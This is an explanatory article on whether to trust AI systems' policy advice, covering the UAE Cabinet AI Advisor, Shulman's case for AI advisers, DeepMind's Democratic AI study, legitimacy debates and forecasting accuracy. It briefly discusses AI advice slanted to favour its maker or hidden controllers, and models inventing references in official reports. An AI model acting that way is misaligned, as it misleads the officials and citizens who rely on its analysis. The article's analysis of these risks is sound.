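# Whether to trust a powerful AI system's advice on social policy, and how such advice can be used to justify a narrow agenda

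## What AI policy advice is and how it reaches a decision

AI policy advice is analysis, written wholly or partly by an artificial intelligence system, of what a government should do. It ranges from a chatbot summarising the evidence on free school meals for a civil servant to a standing system commenting on everything a cabinet discusses. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) now has a standing system of this kind, the Cabinet AI Advisor, which its Cabinet approved on 2 September 2026.

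According to the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the UAE Cabinet's system consists of 32 specialised AI advisors. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet, compare the proposal with practice abroad and with national priorities, and present recommendations drawn from "an approved set of inputs and sources". tbreak (2026), a technology site, repeats the state news agency's report that the system also connects each new topic to past Cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation on it.

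Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said the system would work with ministers 24 hours a day and follow up on their decisions. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a separate system for issuing its decisions, which uses the Advisor and other AI tools. The government has not explained how much of this work the software does. It might only draft the formal text of decisions ministers have already made, or it might do much more.

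Emirati specialists on a government training programme described the Advisor as an aid to ministers that leaves the decision to people. In Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026), a state news agency report whose title begins "Emirati experts", one specialist gave the example of a transport policy that also affects the economy, the environment and the rest of society. Ministries tend to see their own part of such a problem, and he expected the system to connect the parts. Another specialist said that AI's growing role in policymaking needs clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability.

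### How the UAE got there

The UAE became the first country to appoint a minister for AI in October 2017, but its Cabinet did not move to use AI in its own work until April 2025, when it created the Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into the research and drafting of laws. The office relies on a map that links federal and local laws, court rulings, administrative procedures and public services. Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter, reports once that the project was designed to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster and twice that it did so, without describing how anyone measured the gain.

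Two months later Sheikh Mohammed announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the Cabinet from January 2026. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* reported that the system would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would support decisions, analyse them immediately and give technical advice. Middle East AI News reported that the appointment followed a trial in Cabinet meetings.

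In April 2026 the government went further and renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The council reviews policies and laws from across the federal government and makes recommendations to the Cabinet. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* links the change to a target of running half of government sectors, services and operations on agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI plans and carries out a series of steps without a person directing each one. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, chairs the council and also oversees the taskforce for the agentic AI programme, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*. He therefore supervises both the introduction of the technology and a council whose advice the technology helps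 to write.

The programme was still growing in late November, when the Cabinet set out FedAI, a platform for government services (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). Two days later, Gokulan reported that 17 AI partners had joined the wider effort (*UAE's next AI leap*, 2026).

Much about the Advisor remains unpublished. When the government announced it, it did not name the underlying model or the company that supplies it, list the approved sources, or say who approves them. It released no test of the system's past predictions and did not commit to publishing recommendations or disclosing when ministers reject one. It did promise to keep Cabinet matters confidential.

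Cabinets everywhere keep papers secret, and human officials also advise ministers in private. But an outsider can learn something about a human advisor from their career, training, published record or known employer. The 32 advisors have none of these. An outsider can't tell whether they are 32 different models or one model with 32 sets of instructions, and the difference affects how much weight their agreement deserves.

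### Language models and social policy

The Advisor very probably runs on large language models, though the government has not confirmed it. These are AI systems that answer questions and write analysis, and today's chatbots and AI agents are built on them. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of books, websites and other documents. They then train it further on examples and ratings so that its answers take the form they want.

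The answer such a system gives an official depends on the question, the model's training, standing instructions that the operator has written and the official may never see, and any documents someone has supplied. An agent is a model with tools that let it search a database, run a calculation or hand part of the job to another agent. The system does not have a fixed opinion on housing benefit, for example, in the way a professor of housing might, so the same model can recommend something else if it is given other instructions or documents.

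Social policy is what a government does about people's living conditions, including pensions and benefits, health care, schools, housing and access to transport. Almost any choice in these fields leaves some people better off and others worse off, if only because the money could have been spent elsewhere. A policy recommendation is a statement that the government should choose one option over the others. It therefore requires a prediction of what each option would do and a judgement of how much each effect matters, and data alone cannot supply that judgement.

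### From the question to the public justification

In this hypothetical example, a city has enough money for one transport project, and the mayor asks an AI system whether to make buses free or widen the main road into the centre. The table follows the system's advice through seven steps and lists the UAE's announcements beside each one.

| Step | In the city | In the UAE system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone poses a question | The mayor asks which project would do residents more good for the same money | The Cabinet's agenda supplies the subjects |
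| Someone chooses the sources | Officials supply passenger counts, traffic surveys and studies from other cities | The system uses an approved set; the government has not published the list |
| The system predicts effects | It estimates how much bus passengers and drivers would each gain | It assesses financial, economic, social and environmental impact |
| Someone, or the system, values the effects | A saved bus fare has to count for more or less than a saved half-hour in traffic | The system links each subject to national priorities; the government has published no weights |
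| The system writes a recommendation | "Widen the road" | It gives a final recommendation on each subject |
| An official acts on it | The mayor accepts, changes or ignores the advice | Ministers decide, and an AI-supported system helps to issue the decision |
| The government justifies the decision | The mayor tells residents that the analysis favoured the road | The government has made no commitment to publish the Advisor's reasoning |

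The table gives the official order, but real decisions often depart from it. A mayor who promised the road during the election may have chosen it before asking for advice. Written advice also mixes prediction with valuation. "The road is the better investment" includes a judgment about whose gains count, though it sounds like a finding about traffic. A reader who sees only that sentence cannot separate the prediction from the judgment.

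People outside the government are in an even worse position, because they mostly hear the advice at the end, as a reason a politician gives for something already decided. By then several parties have had a chance to shape it: the company that trained the model, the office that wrote its instructions, whoever approved the sources, and whoever chose which answers to release. Each can be called a controller of the system, and one person or office may fill several of these roles. Whoever decides what goes on the UAE's approved list, for example, is a controller because they determine what the system may read before it writes anything.

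### What it means to trust the advice

Suppose the system in the city estimates that free buses would save 100,000 passengers, most of them on low incomes, €200 a year each, or €20 million in total. The wider road would save 20,000 commuters, most of them better off, €1,500 a year each in time and fuel, or €30 million in total. Suppose these estimates are exactly right. The system counts every euro equally, so it recommends the road.

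Suppose that most residents think a euro saved by a poor household should count twice as much as a euro saved by a comfortable one. With that weighting, the buses win by 40 to 30. The recommendation changes to the buses once the poor household's euro counts more than one and a half times as much as the other. The system made no error about buses or roads, so people were right to trust its accuracy, but they were wrong to trust its values, because it weighed the effects in a way that most of the people living with the result would reject.

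Trust in whoever controls the system is also a separate matter. A system might use the residents' weights and recommend the buses, but belong to a road-building firm. The firm can change the instructions or the sources before the next question without anyone outside noticing. Even if this advice is accurate and fits the residents' values, it gives them little reason to rely on later advice. Conversely, a scrupulous public body using weights that everyone accepts may operate a system that badly overestimates how many people will take the bus.

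Whether to trust an AI system's policy advice depends on its accuracy, its values and who controls it, and each requires different evidence. Analysts can check accuracy by comparing predictions with what later happened, if someone kept the predictions. Values can't be checked this way, so the best anyone can do is publish the weight given to each value and ask the people affected whether they accept it. Assessing control means examining institutions to learn who can alter the system, who would find out, and what would happen to anyone who abused it.

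Of the rules the specialist asked for, those on verification concern accuracy, and those on transparency and accountability mainly concern control. Transparency would at least let people see which weights the system uses, but it would not settle which weights it should use. The UAE's answer to that question is "national priorities", which the government sets itself.

When a system's record justifies one kind of trust, people tend to give it the other kinds too. A system that has forecast school enrolment correctly for three years will seem reliable when it recommends closing a school, though the forecast and the recommendation rest on different grounds. Much of the hope for AI policy advice concerns its accuracy, speed and breadth of analysis, while much of the worry concerns the other two kinds of trust. Supporters and critics can therefore agree on how well a system predicts and still disagree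 on whether to use it.

### How far governments already use it

The UAE is unusual in giving its system a name, a launch date and a role alongside ministers. Elsewhere, the use of AI in policy work is more scattered and much harder to count, because it can be as small as one official using a chatbot for a paragraph in a briefing. In March 2024 the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported that 70 per cent of the government bodies it surveyed were piloting AI or planning to use it, according to evidence given to a UK Parliament committee. That figure is old for this subject, and it covers every use of AI, from answering phones to detecting fraud.

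Some British tools do help with policymaking. Parlex, a research assistant that searches what members of parliament have said and asked, was rolled out to the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office in November 2025 and has more than 700 active users. It is partly meant to help officials refine a policy before they introduce it. In the bus example, a tool like this would help the mayor's staff identify councillors likely to object.

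In 2024 the British government used AI to help analyse responses to its Strategic Defence Review, a wide-ranging study of what the armed forces should be for. Army Technology reported that more than 1,700 people and organisations had sent in over 8,000 answers. A minister said that the three human reviewers alone made the decisions on drafting, but that assurance doesn't cover the earlier sorting and summarising, which can affect what reviewers notice among so many answers. When Army Technology asked which AI program was used, the review's secretariat refused to name it, saying that disclosure would probably harm strategy development and operational capability.

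The UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track how often AI contributes to its policy papers, according to a freedom of information request reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). The request also showed that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI output. If a wrong figure from a chatbot entered a policy document, the ministry would have no central record to search for similar errors.

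Britain has a public register of algorithms in government, but its threshold is high. In a ministerial answer of February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the government said the register covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public". A system like the UAE's Advisor would surely qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot may well not when an official asks it for the arguments against a benefit cut and pastes four of them into a note to the minister. The minister's decision could still depend on that note.

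Irish departments limit how civil servants use AI, while Britain's defence ministry leaves the matter to its staff. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reported in August that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but may not use AI to generate answers to the media or to TDs, the members of the lower house of parliament. The ban protects the government's public explanation of a decision, but does much less about the earlier analysis, where a model's choice of evidence could shape the policy that an official then defends in their own words.

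Pressure to use more AI is growing in Ireland too. In November ministers there received a paper, prepared for a Cabinet committee, arguing that AI should prompt them to rethink how government operates. The paper emphasised better services and shorter waiting times for citizens, according to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026).

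## The argument that AI policy analysis would leave people better off

In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman made one of the most detailed arguments for giving AI a large part in policymaking. He was describing future systems that would outperform human experts and whose honesty people could check for themselves. He thought governments with such advisers would avoid many of the mistakes that cause deaths and waste money.

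### From cheap answers to better policy

Shulman's argument starts with disputes that look like clashes of opinion but depend partly on facts. For example, people with different loyalties disagree about how much pupils fall behind when schools close for a term. That question has a true answer, though it may be hard or expensive to find.

An article published by JRF, a British charity that works on poverty, explained that pulling together the evidence on a policy question by hand takes teams of experts, who have to filter, assess and summarise tens of thousands of items. A minister who needs a position within days will decide with less evidence than that.

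Shulman's next premise is that AI makes this work cheap, because officials, scientists and journalists mostly do cognitive work and AI can supply that in bulk. An early example is Policy Atlas, a tool built by the British innovation charity Nesta that finds and summarises policy evidence from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reported that government departments have piloted it on live policy questions, with 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care. A pilot of that size can show whether officials find the tool useful, but not whether their policies improved.

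Easy access to policy advice makes no difference unless someone with power wants it. Shulman thinks leaders do, because policies that work, or at least please voters, help them stay in office. They don't have to rely on a stranger's system, because their own allies can build or inspect one. A president who can't find enough trusted experts for every agency could use AI advisers instead.

Shulman's last premise is that a politician who ignored a reliable system's advice and failed would look much worse if everyone knew what the system had recommended. He calls this imaginary system "HonestGPT". He said the effect on politics could be enormous even if only 5 per cent of voters took its assessments seriously and switched parties because of them.

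This argument works only if the AI's advice is public. In the UAE, where Cabinet matters stay confidential, outsiders can't criticize a minister for rejecting a particular recommendation. Secret advice influences policy only as far as leaders have their own motives for following it.

The argument doesn't require the AI's answers to be certain. Suppose the best reading of the evidence gives a claim a 70 per cent chance of being true. People who find the claim convenient will treat it as certain, and their opponents will treat it as false. Shulman expects much of the benefit to come from replacing both positions with an honest estimate of 70 per cent, on thousands of questions that more data will never fully settle.

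Shulman also pointed out that if a government asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, and the answer favours OpenAI, the government has good reason to doubt it. A more capable model would not remove that doubt, and might only produce a more persuasive case for OpenAI. He therefore considers it critical to be able to verify an AI adviser's honesty, and he proposes that rival parties audit such systems jointly.

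### What an honest adviser might have done about COVID-19

Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he followed from before the outbreak to the vaccination campaigns. He put the damage at more than $10 trillion and said that spending as much as $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worthwhile. If a $10 trillion pandemic came once every fifty years (a rate chosen here for illustration), the average cost would be $200 billion a year, so a programme that halved the risk would be worth up to $100 billion a year. Experts already knew that coronaviruses were dangerous, but governments didn't spend accordingly.

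Some of that money could have paid for a surveillance network able to identify the new virus when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan. Local officials there may have wanted to keep bad news from their superiors. In Shulman's version, an AI adviser tells them what a reasonable official would do given the country's interests, and following that advice protects them if someone complains later. Leaders in Beijing also have a forecast of what an uncontrolled outbreak would do to the economy and their own reputation.

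The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped other organisations from testing for the virus while its own test was faulty and late. Shulman imagines that an AI adviser the president trusts shows him how the delay could hurt his chances of re-election and recommends overruling the CDC.

He argued that Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production of vaccines before trials had finished, should have spent at least ten times as much. European governments haggled over prices and got fewer early doses, losing $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. Politicians had reason to be timid, because they would be embarrassed if they bought a vaccine that failed but might never be blamed for buying too little, too late. If the public had known that the best available estimate favoured buying early, politicians would also have risked blame for waiting.

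The adviser would also have pushed for challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the virus to learn sooner whether a vaccine works. Shulman thinks these trials could have brought vaccines forward by months. He expects an AI system would have found the specific delays, such as a committee going home for the weekend when it could have decided three days earlier.

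These improvements are easier to list now than they were in early 2020, though some people did argue for them then. Shulman says that the experts who best understood the situation were the most likely to believe that vaccines could come quickly. So in his example, governments most lacked a way to tell which experts to believe. His argument therefore depends at least as much on credibility as on intelligence. Forecasts also can't settle how much risk volunteers in challenge trials may take for other people's benefit.

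Shulman sees an advantage in politicians being able to cite the AI's advice to deflect blame for controversial decisions. This helps if the advice is sound and the only obstacle is a minister's fear of blame. But a minister could deflect blame just as easily with poor or rigged advice. Deflecting blame is also in tension with Shulman's point about voters, who can punish bad decisions only if they know who is responsible.

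### An AI system that learned to win votes

Shulman's argument is a prediction, but an earlier experiment tested a small part of it. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, asked whether an AI system could design a way of sharing money that people would vote for.

Four people played an online investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds, every player received some coins, kept as many as they liked and put the rest into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a "referee" shared it out according to a rule. One player always received 10 coins a round. The other three also received 10 each in the equal version of the game, and otherwise each received the same smaller amount.

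The researchers compared the AI's rule with three standard ones. An example round shows how the standard rules differ. The rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, each poorer player puts in both of their 2 coins, and the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule for sharing the fund | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 3.2 |
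| In proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed ("liberal egalitarian") | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule had a drawback. Under equal shares, a player got back only 0.4 of each coin they contributed, so people took advantage of each other's generosity and contributions fell. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but preserved the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon contributed more, but the rich player, who had the most to contribute, did not.

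To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and shifts towards those that score well. The score was the number of votes from the simulated players. The team tested the resulting rule on real people, added the new data to the simulation and repeated the process.

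The rule that emerged looked broadly liberal egalitarian, except that it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. In the final tests, people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use again. The AI's rule won 66 per cent of votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. Under the most unequal conditions, it won 47 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was too close to an even split to show a preference for either.

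The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. New players preferred the AI's rule to these referees by 63 per cent to 37. The human referees gave poorer players too little credit for contributing generously from their small funds.

These results support the idea that an AI system can find a policy people like better than the familiar options, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Every voter had lived under both rules for ten rounds and seen everyone's payouts, whereas nobody can live through two pension systems before choosing one. The system also succeeded by learning from thousands of records of real play. When the team trained another version on simulated players who maximised their own earnings, it paid out mostly to the poorer players whenever endowments were unequal. The rich player stopped contributing,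 everyone suffered, and 57 per cent of people preferred the version trained on human behaviour.

Koster and colleagues said their results did not support "AI government". They warned that maximising votes can sacrifice a minority to a majority, and argued that elected people should keep control of putting policy into practice.

Later work used language models to look for agreement between people. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) describe one such study in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a review co-written by two members of the DeepMind team. People wrote down their opinions privately, and a model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's endorsement. Participants preferred these statements to ones written by humans, and the process moved them towards the same side of the argument. Another study produced a set of statements that met a mathematical standard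 for representing the range of opinion in a group. This research helps find out what people want, but it doesn't answer Shulman's question of what would work.

### Learning from failed policies

Laura Gilbert, a former director of the Incubator for AI at 10 Downing Street, made a more practical case in November 2026. Her *How AI can transform policymaking* compares new tools with policymaking as she saw it. She writes that, more than once, she watched four men from the same school create a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning.

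Her main example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014. It put 21 private companies in charge of low- and medium-risk offenders and paid them partly by results. Reoffending figures take two years to produce and can't be attributed to a single provider, so the ministry was paying for results it could not properly measure. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who reoffended committed 22 per cent more offences each. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

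The ministry ran no pilot and went ahead despite objections from probation staff. An AI system that predicted failure would have repeated what those staff were already saying. It could have helped only if ministers had found it harder to ignore than their own staff, which again depends on its credibility.

Gilbert's other example fits the case for AI policy analysis better. In 2022 the ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", on the grounds that such language damaged public confidence. Gilbert found no polling on whether the public cared, but there was 60 years of research on how labels affect people with convictions. She found no clean study showing that the word "resident" reduces reoffending. Still, a literature search would at least have given the decision-maker the existing evidence, and AI tools can now do much of that search in an afternoon.

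In an interview with Rutkowska for the website Apolitical, Gilbert advised officials to start with a problem and not with the technology. Pignataro (2026) reports in *Predicting the Future?* that at a 2025 conference Gilbert covered failures of government algorithms, including the system that graded British pupils' exams in 2020 and set off street protests. She also presented Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of 284 political experts. They predicted events only slightly better than chance and worse than fairly simple statistical models, but remained very confident. People can take that finding as a reason to use AI or as a warning about prediction itself. Gilbert leaned towards the warning, and urged her audience to spend less effort guessing what comes next and more on building the future they want.

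### Knowledge, interests and trust

Wiblin put a similar doubt to Shulman, that some facts about society might be impossible to discover without an experiment, however intelligent the AI. MacQuillan, writing for JRF's programme on AI for public good, grants that AI's statistical patterns look useful to policymakers but argues that they can't address the structural problems that block real change. Patterns in past data also mislead when a new policy changes how people behave.

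Shulman replied that some people consistently forecast better than others, which would be impossible if there were nothing to know. Economists and doctors also understand far more than they did 200 years ago. But he accepts that there has been only one world history, with so few recessions that even a brilliant forecaster would learn less about economies than a program learns about the game of Go from millions of matches.

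His reply shows that better predictions are possible, but a minister still can't tell from it whether the prediction in a particular briefing is good enough to act on. The Democratic AI experiment suggests that the doubt is partly justified, since the system needed repeated tests on real people. For a policy like Transforming Rehabilitation, the most valuable advice may have been to run a pilot first. An AI adviser could recommend that, if the people who control it are willing to wait for the results.

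Wiblin also worried that politics is partly a fight over power. An opposition party might ask its own AI how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman answered that most people would find such sabotage horrible, and that it works mainly because voters blame the wrong people. An AI adviser that could separate the damage done by a hurricane from that done by a slow government response would make sabotage less rewarding.

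This reply deals with sabotage better than with ordinary conflicts of interest. In the COVID example, a vaccine served both the president's wish for re-election and the public, but a leader's interests often differ from the public's. A system that advises a leader on how to win will sometimes recommend a policy that benefits a few marginal districts and harms everyone else, and that advice will be excellent by the leader's standards. Even a policy honestly chosen to maximise total benefit can leave some people worse off. Better information makes governments more effective at whatever they are trying to do, so the argument works best where elections, courts and a free press already push them towards the public interest.

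People may also refuse to believe an AI that gives good advice. Shulman answers that leaders can act on advice they trust without first persuading the whole country. For everyone else, he hopes AI systems built by rivals will agree. He imagined Grok, Elon Musk's model, telling conservatives that opposition to vaccines was killing conservative voters, and ChatGPT telling progressives things they didn't want to hear. Scientists of every religion agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived, and he thinks agreement between AI systems from opposed camps could persuade outsiders in the same way. But that agreement would be good evidence only if the systems reached their answers independently, which is doubtful when developers train them on much the same text.

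Shulman expects AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse, and his best guess is much better. It could get worse because people like news that flatters their side, and some may ask an AI to protect their beliefs from challenge. A government could also use AI to do this to its whole population.

### Expertise and the right to rule

An adviser that met all these objections could still face one about democracy, which the philosopher David Estlund put to the economist Bryan Caplan in a 2006 debate in the online journal Cato Unbound. Estlund imagined Caplan arguing that economists should have more votes because they know best. He calls this the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, he said, showing that Catholics were right about religion would give them the right to rule.

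Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better. But he argues that a claim to superior knowledge justifies authority only if it is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken. Reasonable people may doubt the experts, because a highly educated group may share a bias that nobody has yet thought to look for.

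Caplan replied to Estlund in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He argued that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critical review, argues that Estlund's reasoning does not rule out every form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. The review still agrees with him that greater expertise need not bring greater authority.

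In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher extended Estlund's worry about experts to algorithms. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure how people take part in public decisions, even if officials still sign them. He argues that decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results are good.

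He compares this with an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is room. This saves space, but workers can no longer find anything without the software. A government might adopt one useful system after another until nobody, including the officials in charge, could understand how it reached its decisions. Commercial secrecy would make this worse, and so would building new programs on old ones.

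Danaher accepts that algorithms may catch tax evaders or treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, and he doesn't conclude that governments should abandon them. But he is pessimistic about the remedies. Human review could hand power to the few experts able to conduct it. Giving every citizen a personal AI assistant might help them understand a decision, but someone has to build the assistants, and people might start deferring to them too.

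Danaher was writing about data-mining software that often gave no reasons. Today's language models can explain a recommendation in plain words, which makes the problem he raised look smaller, but a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the answer. Contrary to Danaher's fear, Shulman thinks people will eventually be able to inspect an AI's reasoning more closely than a human adviser's.

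In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) thinks that Danaher's argument oversimplifies. According to Volkov, opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads rulers to violate their duties to the public, and an algorithm does not seem to have such duties. Standards made for human rulers may therefore not apply to it. When an AI only gives advice, however, a human minister still makes the decision and owes the public an explanation. The minister can't fully explain the decision without being able to explain the advice.

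Henrik Sætra, a Norwegian scholar, cautiously defends AI government in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020). He starts from the premise that AI is better than human decision-makers in certain areas, and concludes that if it became good enough at forming policy, it "may, in theory" bring better participation, more legitimacy and more efficient government. A University of Oslo summary of his position adds that this depends on conditions about control and about who sets society's direction, and warns against careless talk of "democratic" AI. That warning applies to the DeepMind experiment, whose players voted between two rules but had no say in the game or the system's goal. In a later interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that democracies always contain some technocracy but should be wary of going "all out".

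*AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, a 2020 conference address, took the strictest position. It would allow AI to help with the low-level machinery of government but gives it no legitimate role in defining policy. That rule might exclude even a system that designs a tax for ministers to approve.

Estlund's argument is only about who may give orders, and a minister can listen to an economist or an AI system without obeying either. But Shulman's argument relies on ministers facing consequences for rejecting good advice. The more serious those consequences are, the less free a minister is to refuse, and the closer the adviser comes to giving orders.

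When an official rejects an AI system's policy advice, it matters whether they are rejecting its forecasts or its value judgments. If rival parties have tested the system's traffic forecasts and found them accurate, a mayor who dismisses them should expect trouble from voters, just as a mayor who ignored the fire service would. But suppose the system recommends widening a road, and the mayor accepts all its forecasts but makes the buses free instead. The mayor has rejected only the system's view of whose gains matter more, and the system has no more authority on that question than any resident.

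## How accurate AI policy analysis is

The best AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters at estimating whether an event will happen. There is much less evidence that they can predict what effects a policy would have, which recommendations mostly depend on.

Policy analysis combines several tasks, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Task | In the city | How someone could check the answer |
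|---|---|---|
| Summarising evidence | What have other cities learned about free buses? | Read the studies |
| Forecasting events | Will bus use rise by 10 per cent next year? | Wait a year |
| Predicting a policy's effect | How much would free fares add to bus use? | Run a trial, or compare similar cities |
| Simulating a population | How would commuters, students and pensioners each react? | Compare the simulation with real people |
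| Judging between proposals | Which of two transport plans is better? | Ask experts, who may disagree |

### Summarising evidence and drafting recommendations

Official reviews often end with recommendations, so researchers can compare a model's advice with what people wrote. Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, collected 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious harm to children. Two people went through each report and kept only the recommendations that clearly rested on particular evidence, 493 in all. The researchers then gave three models the evidence and asked them to write their own recommendations.

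Specialists with policymaking experience rated 240 recommendations by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On a scale from 1 to 3, the recommendations averaged about 2.8 for relevance to the evidence and 2.5 for agreement with the human version. The specialists judged that an agency could put about 60 per cent of them into practice.

That rate is useful for first drafts, but nobody tested whether acting on the recommendations would have protected a child or improved a care home. People had also already done much of the work by finding the relevant evidence in long reports. Because the reports were public, the models may have been trained on some of the human recommendations. The quality of the advice also depended partly on who wrote the instructions, since specialists' instructions produced better results than general ones.

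Explaining a proposed law can be harder, because the reasons for it may lie in local politics. In Romania, an official memorandum sets out the case for each proposal. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models 15 proposals without their memoranda and asked them to write the most likely memorandum for each. Each model made five attempts per proposal, and another AI model scored how closely the results matched the official text, from 1 to 5. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged about 4.6, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.

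The models did best on laws that implemented European Union directives or changed procedures, where the official reasons follow a familiar pattern. They did worst on politically unusual proposals, such as one that reserved money for a particular religious institution. For these proposals, they tended to give plausible general reasons instead of the real political ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 usually found the right kinds of argument, but some of them contained invented article numbers, wrong dates and false references to institutions. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap", because busy readers are less likely to check the details of a fluent, well-organised argument.

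These scores probably make the models look better than they are. The AI judge never gave a score below 3, and it tended to score longer answers higher. An official memorandum also presents the supporters' case for a law, so a model can match it closely without saying anything true about what the law would do.

### Invented references in official reports

Errors like these have already reached governments. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte reviewed a system that the Australian government uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version and agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed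 that its team had used GPT-4o but did not attribute the false references to the model. The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed.

The evidence of AI use in the US "Make America Healthy Again" report of May 2025 is more circumstantial. A presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wrote the report, which was about chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies cited in the report did not appear to exist. The Washington Post then found that some of the report's web links contained a marker that OpenAI's tools add to references. The White House blamed formatting problems and corrected the report, but did not confirm that anyone had used AI.

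Later models have made similar mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in 2025, more than a year after GPT-4o, invented details about Romanian law. Neither the Romanian study nor the one by Edwards and colleagues measured how often the more capable models released since then invent references. A tool that searches a library before it answers should invent fewer references, but it can still cite a real study for something the study did not find. An official would have to read the study to notice the error.

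### Forecasting events

The best evidence of accuracy comes from forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest covering many kinds of events, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

In a separate contest, AI systems scored almost as well as professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 93 times in 100 (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

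Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots to a team did not help either, and a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals. The UAE's Cabinet therefore can't assume that 32 AI advisors will give better advice than a few good ones.

On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best specialised AI forecasters also nearly matched the typical superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, scoring 68.8 to 68.9 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general language models scored a little over 61.

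A forecaster who was always certain and always right would score 100 on this test, and one who called everything 50-50 would score 50. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to everything that later happened and 31.1 per cent to everything that didn't. Even the best forecasters, human or AI, score closer to guessing than to perfection. A minister who plans around a single forecast, even from a good source, will often have to change the plan.

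The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones, which weakens the comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* adjusts for this with a statistical estimate, but says the estimate becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

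Even so, forecasts of this quality are now far easier to get. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. He estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. A ministry could soon get a forecast as good as a superforecaster's on almost any event it cares about, the same day.

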